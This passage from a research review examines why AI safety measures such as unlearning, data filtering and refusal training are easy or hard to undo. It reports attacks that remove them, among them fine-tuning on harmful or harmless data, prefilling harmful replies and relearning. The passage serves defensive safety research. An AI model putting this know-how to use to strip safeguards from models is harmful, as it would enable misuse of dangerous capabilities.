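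To check how well biology was separated from other subjects, they ran passages from each subject through each model and averaged the final-layer activations over each passage. They then scaled the averages so that each passage became a point on a sphere and each subject formed a cloud of points. One measure compares the spread within two clouds to the distance between them, and the other two compare the clouds' distributions. On all three, biology moved further from the other subjects as masking increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

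Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from each model with RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent pushes hardest against the words that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. They compared the models at equal forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, retain loss rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. Under weight divergence regularisation, it rose only about 1.3 times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped.

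This is good evidence that entanglement causes off-target damage, though masking probably changed more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology in a few weights, which could itself make removal cleaner. When Shilov and colleagues masked throughout training in a very similar set-up, the model learnt biology only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The same 0.4 rise in loss may therefore represent different amounts of forgetting in different models. Each level of masking also had only one trained model, and under RMU the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

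### The missing relearning test

Wybitul and colleagues did not fine-tune the models after unlearning, so their study doesn't show whether entanglement makes unlearning easier to reverse. The obvious next experiment is to unlearn biology from each of the same six models until the loss has risen by the same amount, fine-tune them on biology articles outside the test set, and count the steps until each model returns to its original loss.

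The shared-representation account predicts that the ordinary model would recover fastest. But a separated model could recover faster, because it keeps biology in a small set of weights and an attacker might only have to restore those. The test would need controls that were not trained on biology, since masking may affect how fast a model learns the subject from scratch. It could also vary the damage within each model while holding forgetting constant, to see whether damage still predicts recovery speed when entanglement is fixed.

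The closest existing work is Tang and Khanna (2026), *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. They add a term to the unlearning loss that pulls together a model's representations of a forget example and its paraphrase, and pushes both away from retain examples. The term cut measured entanglement by up to 88% without harming performance on retained material, and it made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover. Without it, 32 steps of fine-tuning reversed more than half of the unlearning done by SimNPO. But the term also improved the overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. Because it changed how well the models forgot as well as how they stored the material, the extra durability may not come from separation alone.

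### Deleting the reserved weights

Shilov and colleagues designed gradient masking as a removal method. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the resulting model with RMU and with two models trained on data filtered in different ways. A weak filter removed biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

They express off-target damage as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less training compute. For the attack, they fine-tuned on an equal mix of biology and other text until the biology loss matched the ordinary model's.

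| Method | Penalty, general knowledge | Penalty, neighbouring subjects | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | – | – | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they trained on other articles in the freed steps. Gradient masking had a larger penalty on general knowledge but withstood the attack about as well as filtering. The whole Wikipedia dataset contains roughly 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker needed about two thirds as much text, which looks more like teaching the subject again than recovering it.

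To test whether gradient masking seems durable only because it leaves a weaker model, Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had about the same general loss. The weak-filter checkpoint took about as long to recover as the masked model. Lower general ability might therefore explain masking's 25-step lead over the weak filter, but it could hardly explain the 300-step lead over RMU.

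RMU may be evidence against the idea that damage predicts how easily training is undone. Wybitul and colleagues found that it barely raised the retain loss, even in their ordinary model, which had the same size and training data as the model Shilov and colleagues used. If RMU also did little damage in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, which used somewhat different settings, then a method that did very little damage was by far the easiest to reverse.

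Separating knowledge can also make a model worse. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) used a form of gradient masking to confine memorised passages to particular neurons. The model was worse than a standard one even before they removed those neurons, and removal did more harm as training went on. Masking also doesn't isolate knowledge that a model already has. When *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied it alone to a pretrained model, the model still answered 68.4% of hazardous questions correctly after the dedicated weights were removed.

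In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details in chosen weights and tested whether knowing the location helped to unlearn them. A simple method that used the known location removed the most planted information, did the least harm to retained material and best resisted attempts to bring the details back. SimNPO did not target the right weights but also scored well on the usual tests of forgetting and retention. Its unlearning was easier to reverse, except for numerical details, and the test scores did not reveal this weakness.

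### Two models with the same outputs

The strongest evidence against using off-target damage as a predictor comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025). Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the word probabilities of a teacher. The teacher had 100 million parameters and was trained only on English. Lee and colleagues trained two students to match its outputs on both English and Korean text. One student started as a model that had already learnt both languages, and the other started with random weights.

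Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, with KL divergence close to zero. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned them on Korean for up to 500 steps, trying ten learning rates. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights took about as long as the teacher. The same pattern appeared in larger models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

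The teacher was never trained on the forget set, so it is the ideal baseline for measuring off-target damage. Neither student differed appreciably from it, yet unlearning was much easier to reverse in one than in the other. No test of the students' outputs on that kind of text could have predicted this difference. The models are very small, but one clear counterexample refutes a general rule that unlearning is hard to undo if it does no off-target damage.

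A developer normally has no such teacher, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned the removed skills much more slowly. In arithmetic, the student of the RMU teacher was less durable than the student of a teacher trained to be maximally uncertain about multiplication and division. The RMU teacher was also worse at addition and subtraction, answering 62% of problems correctly, against 80% for the other teacher and 87.5% for the original model. That fits the hypothesis, but the RMU teacher had kept more of the unwanted skill (6.8% accuracy against 1.3%), so its student had more to copy.

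Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one, usually until it regains 95% of that model's performance on retained material. Higher values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive.

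Deliberately damaging the model and then repairing it made unlearning more durable in UNDO, whereas repair brought harmful answers back in the experiment by Ko and colleagues. UNDO avoids this because it repairs the model by training it to imitate one that no longer displays the unwanted skill, and because much of what the old weights stored is gone.

The damage that remains depends on how much repair the developer can do. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. Lee and colleagues used only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original amount, for a test on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.49 at α = 0.25, to 0.37 at α = 0.35, and to chance at α = 0.6. They chose α = 0.25, which slowed relearning, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between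 durability and general ability.

### Models that never read the material

Filtering the pretraining data avoids having to remove knowledge from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 related to dangerous biology, or 8 to 9% of documents. Looser versions used a classifier to review the flagged documents and kept some of them.

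Filtering barely changed average accuracy on four general benchmarks, which was 56.1% without filtering and between 55.5% and 57.9% with it. On hazardous biology questions that did not show the answer options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to between 24.4% and 26.8%, about the level of guessing. Filtering might damage other capabilities more than these benchmarks show, since more than half of the documents that the word list flagged in one evaluation were harmless.

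The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model. The circuit breakers affected general ability about as little as filtering did and suppressed multiple-choice answers slightly better. Yet fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers and had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Damage to general ability therefore did not predict which of the two methods would be easier to undo.

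Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced off-target damage further by removing individual words from the training data rather than whole documents. They tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. For the same loss on medical text, their method harmed that knowledge less than document filtering did. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. It was also about ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

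Low damage and durability occur together here, but neither need cause the other. If a model never learnt the material, an attacker has nothing to recover, and there is nothing to remove at the risk of damaging other knowledge. The bilingual student had equally little damage, but its Korean was easier to recover because it had once learnt the language.

The experiments above all concern knowledge and skills. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. A model can be willing to comply without knowing any particular fact, so there may be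 no set of documents whose removal would prevent compliance.

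## Shallow alignment in refusal-trained models

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge, possibly only slightly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. If so, refusal training could leave nearly everything else in the model intact and still be easy to undo, which would count against the idea that off-target capability damage predicts how easily safety training is undone.

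### Comparing models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared the original Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B models with versions that their developers had trained for chat and safety. The safety-trained models' refusals were very uniform. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

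Much of the models' safety comes from the opening words of their refusals. When Qi and colleagues made base models with no safety training start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learnt from ordinary text that people seldom follow an apology with detailed instructions. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making the model likely to open with an apology.

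To see whether it had done only that, the researchers paired each request $x$ with a harmful answer $y$. They gave both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and compared their predictions for token $k$:

$$D_k = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence between the safety-trained model and the original was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has started, the safety-trained model continues it much as the original would. Consistent with this, the safety-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when its reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when it began with forty.

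The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. In an extreme case, training can reduce the first factor to zero for a harmful answer while the second stays at one. The answer then never appears in testing, but the model would still complete it if given the first token.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training gives a model no reason to learn to refuse beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example refusals don't start them halfway through a harmful answer. RLHF scores the model on its own replies, so once these reliably open with a refusal, it hardly ever penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

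Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. After "I apologize, but I", even a model without safety training can predict most of the refusal, so the later tokens have little to teach it. If the model already gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions is smaller than

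$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token did rise sharply after the first few positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike. But it levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the square root equals 1, so the formula doesn't force the later gradients to be small. It is better to read the theory as a reason for training to favour the opening than as a proof that it must stop there.

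Shallowness is also a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for standard preference training and 9.0 for a method that trains in stages, so standard training had some effect there, but a much weaker one.

### Why fine-tuning changes the first tokens most

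Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions most where they are most wrong. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and a later token 0.6. The losses, −log p, are 6.9 and 0.5, and the gradient is also larger for the first token. Training on harmful answers therefore reverses the largest changes from safety training fastest.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradient and the resulting change in predictions were all largest over the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

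Fine-tuning on harmless data also concentrated gradients on the first tokens. Chat training makes models very confident in friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in a typical fine-tuning set go straight to the answer, which produces large gradients on those tokens. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates also weaken refusals. When they trained the model to summarise conversations, the attack success rate was 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

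Their control experiments support this explanation. Starting with a very low learning rate and raising it over the first ten updates cut the attack success rate after the summarising task from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the model learnt the task equally well. The same change did not help with harmful data, where the rate was 88.9% without it and 89.4% with it. Some of the harm from benign fine-tuning may therefore come from a few oversized early updates rather than from learning the task itself.

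### Deeper training and protected openings

Qi and colleagues then tried to make refusals deeper by training the Llama model to refuse 256 harmful requests even after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in the model's own replies to harmless requests, which play the same role as a retain set in unlearning. When the response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate against an older model on general answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

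They also tried protecting the openings during later fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives to the token and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the probability it gave before fine-tuning. This is the NPO factor with the ratio turned upside down, so learning slows as a token becomes *more* likely than it was. With $\beta_t = 2$, a token whose probability has grown tenfold keeps only 2% of its gradient. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ it keeps 89%. The researchers used high values for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

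These are the attack success rates on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning the Llama model:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Deeper safety training | Protected openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
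| School maths | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Deeper training helped preserve refusals a lot when models were further trained on harmless data, but only moderately when the data was harmful. It lowered general quality by only about two points, yet the summarising task undid refusals about eleven times as much in the shallower model. Depth may not be the only reason, since the deeper model had also received more safety training.

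Protecting the first tokens worked against both kinds of data, which is good evidence that they matter. The benign results with this protection are harder to interpret because those runs also used the gradual start, which was nearly as effective alone. Accuracy on school maths after training was 37.4% with the protection and 41.7% without it. When Qi and colleagues applied the strongest constraint to every token, accuracy fell to 2.1%.

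A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose this defence, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. *Safety Offset Learning* also cites an attack that gets past defences confined to the first tokens.

### One hundred harmless examples

Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used DPO, a form of preference learning, to train a Llama-3.1-8B model until it answered none of the harmful requests in the same benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless instructions. The attack success rate was 66.96% after 100 examples and 67.88% after 5,000, so nearly all of the increase came within the first 100.

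They ran a fuller set of tests on models that learnt refusals by example. The attack success rates below, except those in the first column, are for models fine-tuned on 100 harmless instructions. LoRA restricts the changes that fine-tuning can make.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | MMLU before | MMLU after full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
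| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |

The full fine-tuning was harsh enough to lower MMLU scores by 14 to 16 points as well, and LoRA did far less harm to refusals. Refusal loss is easier to separate from capability damage in the Qwen2.5-7B results, where full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered MMLU by only 3 to 5 points but still raised the attack success rate to between 64% and 72%. LoRA doesn't reliably protect refusals either. With 5,000 examples, it raised the attack success rate on one of the Llama models to 58.8%, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of refusal after LoRA training on school maths.

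The two versions with extra safety training allow a rough test of whether capability damage predicts how easily safety training is undone, because both started with an attack success rate of zero. The larger safety set did more damage, lowering Llama's MMLU score by 5.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the smaller set. But the models trained on the larger set usually kept their refusals better after fine-tuning. They had the lower attack success rate in 10 of 12 comparisons across two model families, three fine-tuning methods and two amounts of instruction data (a new count from the published results). They were also trained on about forty times as many safety examples, which could explain both the damage and the more durable refusals.

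### How fine-tuning breaks the route to refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer connects that recognition to a refusal, a connection they call safety routing. Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which Springer and colleagues also used to find the weight changes that most affect safe answers. In the Llama model, the most sensitive direction accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals but only 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity in part of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions.

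They also decoded the model's activations into words at each layer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up higher.

They also copied activations from the model that still refused into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This doesn't show where the fault lay, because the model does almost nothing after the last layer except convert activations into word probabilities, so the copy would have worked wherever the fault was. The results at earlier layers are more informative. Copying there restored less of the preference, which suggests that the changed weights in the late layers could still override the activations copied from the refusing model.

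According to an earlier theory, safety training is undone by a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 examples that should have conflicted least, but the attack success rate still reached between 53% and 71%. Checking gradients before training would therefore have given false reassurance, as we would expect from Springer and colleagues' theory of bending paths.

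### Restoring the refusals

If fine-tuning only breaks a connection, repair should take little training. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase, without any training, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

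The effect of the refusal phrase is weak evidence that anything from safety training had survived, because Qi and colleagues got the same effect in models that had never had safety training. The ten-example repair needs a similar control, which would measure how many examples it takes to teach refusals to a model that has never learnt them.

The repaired models are more informative. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples scored 30.6% on MMLU, down from 66.5%. Fifty safety examples then restored its refusals completely but raised its MMLU score only to 32.7%, so most of the lost knowledge did not return. However, the tests of general ability used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so they would not show whether the repaired models had also started refusing harmless requests.

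### What remains after deep alignment fails

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether deeper refusals survive fine-tuning. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse partway through a harmful answer. When its reply already contained 100 tokens of such an answer, the model still refused 90% of the time. After 50 steps of LoRA training on harmless instructions, it refused 10% of the time.

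These figures measure only the extra depth, which disappeared quickly. They don't mean that the model answered 90% of plain harmful requests. Qi and colleagues measured refusals from the start of the reply, where deeper training did help against fine-tuning on harmless data. The two results can both be true if the deeper part of the behaviour is lost first but gives the opening some protection.

The deep training had also left little visible damage. Before the fine-tuning, the Gemma model refused 12.8% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts in XSTest, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary version, and it refused hardly any questions in seven general benchmarks. A developer checking for over-refusal as a warning sign would have seen nothing wrong. But Zhang and colleagues report that the same kind of training made a Llama-2 model refuse more harmless requests.

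Their own defence uses the markers that open the model's turn in a conversation. They insert these markers partway through a reply and either let the model begin again or read its activations at that point. A simple linear classifier trained on those activations told harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. It still stopped more than 99% of the harmful replies after 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning.

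Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training survives inside the model even when its behaviour suggests otherwise. The classifier alone can't establish this, because any good language model has to distinguish weapon-making instructions from a cake recipe to predict either, and the classifier could be using that distinction. Letting the model begin again gives better evidence, because the model then has to produce the refusal itself. The version that begins again also held up better than deep alignment during fine-tuning.

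Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activations. Zhang and colleagues also saw overlap immediately after the prompt, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The separation appeared later, once the model had written part of an answer and Zhang and colleagues had inserted the markers.

### Small damage without durability

These experiments give little evidence that low capability damage is a sign of durable refusals. A shallow edit changes how a model begins its reply to certain requests. Tests of history or mathematics don't contain such requests, so scores can stay almost the same no matter how fragile the edit is.

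One reply is that the usual measures are too coarse, which is partly right because averaging can hide a change in a few tokens. Suppose safety training shifts the first five tokens of the model's responses to *harmless* requests by a KL divergence of 0.3 each and leaves the other 295 unchanged. The average over the response is 0.005, half the budget that Sondej and colleagues allow for a whole unlearning run. Measuring each position separately would make the change obvious.

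*SAVeR²* (2026) plots KL divergence by position, separately for safety data and general data. Its training method produced a large change throughout the replies to safety prompts and a small one on general text. But the change on safety prompts is the purpose of the training, so it isn't off-target damage. And if shallow refusals are the fragile ones, a developer should worry when the change in later tokens is too small rather than too large.

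One off-target change that might warn that safety training is easily undone is the model's confidence in stock openings when it answers harmless requests. According to Qi and colleagues, this confidence causes the large early updates that disrupt refusals. Researchers could measure it in many safety-trained models, fine-tune them all on the same harmless data and see whether the most confident models lose the most refusals. Even if they did, the cause might be chat training in general rather than refusal training.

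The mixed evidence more likely reflects two different reasons that safety interventions can be fragile. Unlearning may break shared representations, and repairing them brings the harmful knowledge back. Refusal training may instead add a thin layer of behaviour that does little visible damage, so the harmful answers can return without any repair.

The recovery experiments fit this distinction. When Ko and colleagues repaired an unlearned model's answers to harmless questions, harmful answers came back too. In Guo and colleagues' model, refusals returned while general knowledge stayed badly damaged. The distinction may also apply within unlearning, to methods that train a fixed reply such as "I don't know", although JensUn is an exception.

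"Thin" here describes the behaviour, not necessarily the weights behind it. Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that those weights may also serve other abilities, so a model can have both weaknesses, thin safety behaviour and shared weights.

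## The alignment tax and the durability of refusal training and RLHF

Refusal training sometimes greatly reduces a model's general abilities. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax or safety tax, and measure it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Training that only added a thin layer of behaviour should reduce ability very little, so a large tax suggests that the training changed much more than the opening words of a reply. If sharing representations with general abilities also makes refusals fragile, models with a large tax should lose their refusals more easily. Few studies test this, because most that measure the tax stop when safety training ends.

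### Early measurements

Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. To limit the model's loss of general ability, OpenAI mixed a pretraining objective, ordinary text prediction, into the RLHF updates. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* notes that this kind of replay takes more computing power and adds settings to tune.

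Lin and colleagues then made the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Model merging, which averages the weights from before and after the training, was the most effective remedy.

The survey defines the alignment tax as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious, because studies of the tax measure different things under different conditions. It recommends measuring safety, fit to human preferences and task performance together. Measuring the durability of safety training as well would be useful.

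### What two safety datasets cost a reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. They took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on worked reasoning problems, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal answers every harmful request with the same short thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought that end in safe answers.

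| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced harmful answers half as much as DirectRefusal did, but lowered accuracy less than a quarter as much. But on a third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 8 points without reducing harmful answers, which rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

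Some of the capability loss from DirectRefusal may occur because a model trained on the same short thought thousands of times learns to think briefly about everything. This would greatly lower its maths scores without erasing its mathematical knowledge. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement* cites a study in which shorter reasoning traces gave a better balance of safety and reasoning.

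The first two rows of the table are in effect a test of how easily safety training is undone. Training on reasoning problems more than tripled the share of harmful answers, even though it was not intended to undo safety training. But Huang and colleagues did not repeat the reasoning training after adding the safety data. Doing so would have shown whether the DirectRefusal model, which had a high alignment tax, lost its refusals faster than the SafeChain model.

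### Lowering the tax by projection

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tries to prevent the loss by removing from each safety gradient $g$ the part that lies along gradients for general abilities:

$$\tilde g = g - UU^\top g$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients on a small sample of helpful and truthful answers. The remaining update doesn't change the loss on those answers, to first order.

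These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 10,000 safety examples. StrongREJECT tests resistance to harmful requests, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Training | Instruction following | MMLU | StrongREJECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
| Example refusals | 57.1 | 70.0 | 97.3 |
| Example refusals, merged | 64.0 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Example refusals, projected | 60.3 | 70.9 | 94.8 |
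| DPO | 41.2 | 66.2 | 97.7 |
| DPO, projected | 63.8 | 71.6 | 85.9 |

Merging recovered two thirds of the instruction-following ability lost in training on example refusals, but it also lost half the safety gain. This is unsurprising, since merging moves the weights partway back toward their original values. Projection recovered less than a third of the ability and lost only 6% of the safety gain. With DPO, projection recovered most of the ability but reduced safety more. At least some of the alignment tax therefore seems avoidable.

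The paper's headline figure is less convincing. When the researchers used example refusals followed by DPO, projection raised Llama's "average gain" over ten benchmarks from 19.7% to 33.0%. The figure averages percentage changes, so it gives enormous weight to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which the original model scored only 1.9%. Projection raised the score on that test from 0.28% to 3.28%, which adds nearly 16 points to the average, more than the entire improvement. (This is a new calculation from the published scores.)

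The main results include XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, but list it as a measure of safety. Nearly all the scores are multiples of half a point, as expected if they were calculated from the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts rather than its 250 safe ones. They therefore probably measure how often the models refused harmful requests, and provide little evidence about over-refusal.

The main experiments don't fine-tune the finished models either. They do include an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful prompt. On Qwen after DPO, projection lowered the attack's success rate from 54% to 24%. That is encouraging, but a model that resists these prompts may not resist changes to its weights.

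One of the paper's ablations suggests why safety training that interferes little with general abilities could still be easy to disturb. The method normally recomputes the general-ability directions every five steps during DPO. When they were computed only once, Qwen's SimpleQA score was 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% without projection, compared with 3.35% with regular recomputation. Springer and colleagues expect something similar during later fine-tuning, where updates that start outside the sensitive directions can bend into them.

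### Zeroth-order training and small disturbances

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, looked at durability under random noise and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Their method first trains on safety data in the usual way, then takes a few zeroth-order steps, which estimate the gradient without backpropagation:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

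Here $f$ is the safety loss, $v$ is random noise and β sets the size of the noise. Each step compares two versions of the model with slightly altered weights and moves towards the safer one. Over many steps, this favours weights that remain safe when they are changed slightly.

| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | Average accuracy, 11 tasks | Attack success | Attack success after 4-bit quantisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
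| As released | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| After more safety training | 9.41 | 66.5% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| After zeroth-order steps as well | 9.42 | 66.6% | 7.0% | 12.3% |

The extra safety training did some damage, since it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It also made the refusals more robust to quantisation, which raised the attack success rate by 15 points in the released model but only 8 points in the model with extra safety training. Adding the zeroth-order steps reduced the rise to about 5 points with almost no further damage, although this last improvement was only seven requests out of roughly 300.

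This result is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the more damaged model had also received more safety training, so the damage probably didn't protect it. Quantisation is also a poor substitute for fine-tuning, because it disturbs the weights in no consistent direction, whereas fine-tuning pushes them towards new answers. The main experiments don't measure fine-tuning or over-refusal.

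### Safety habits learnt in pretraining

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured general ability, over-refusal and safety after fine-tuning in *Beyond Safe Data*. Their method adds a short label after each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, marking the passage as safe or unsafe. The model learns to write these labels as it generates text, and to stop when it labels its own text unsafe.

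They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way with an ordinary safety-trained model and with SafeLM, which other researchers had pretrained on filtered and rewritten text. The last column gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Model | General ability | Helpful replies to harmless requests | Instruction following | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
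| Ordinary | 47.6% | 93.7% | 27.4% | above 75% |
| SafeLM | 51.7% | 88.7% | 13.1% | above 75% |
| Safety labels, with provider's help | 46.8% | 96.0% | 28.1% | 7.0% |
| Safety labels, without it | 46.8% | 96.0% | 28.1% | 79.5% |

The provider helps by mixing 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data, which Li and colleagues did for all three models, and by starting each reply with the marker that opens a safety label. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip both. Without these measures, even fine-tuning on school maths raised the labelled model's attack success rate from zero to 20.75%. The last two rows describe the same model with the same damage, so the large difference in durability must come from the conditions of the attack.

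Li and colleagues also built a world of invented drugs, in which a harmful request asks which drug would cause a bad outcome. Removing only the statements that answered such requests wasn't enough, because small models could work out the answers from the rest. After harmless fine-tuning, these models gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. Removing every mention of bad outcomes brought that rate close to zero, but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Safety labels reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.2% with an accuracy of 75.0%, so two very durable models differed by 21 points in accuracy on permitted questions.

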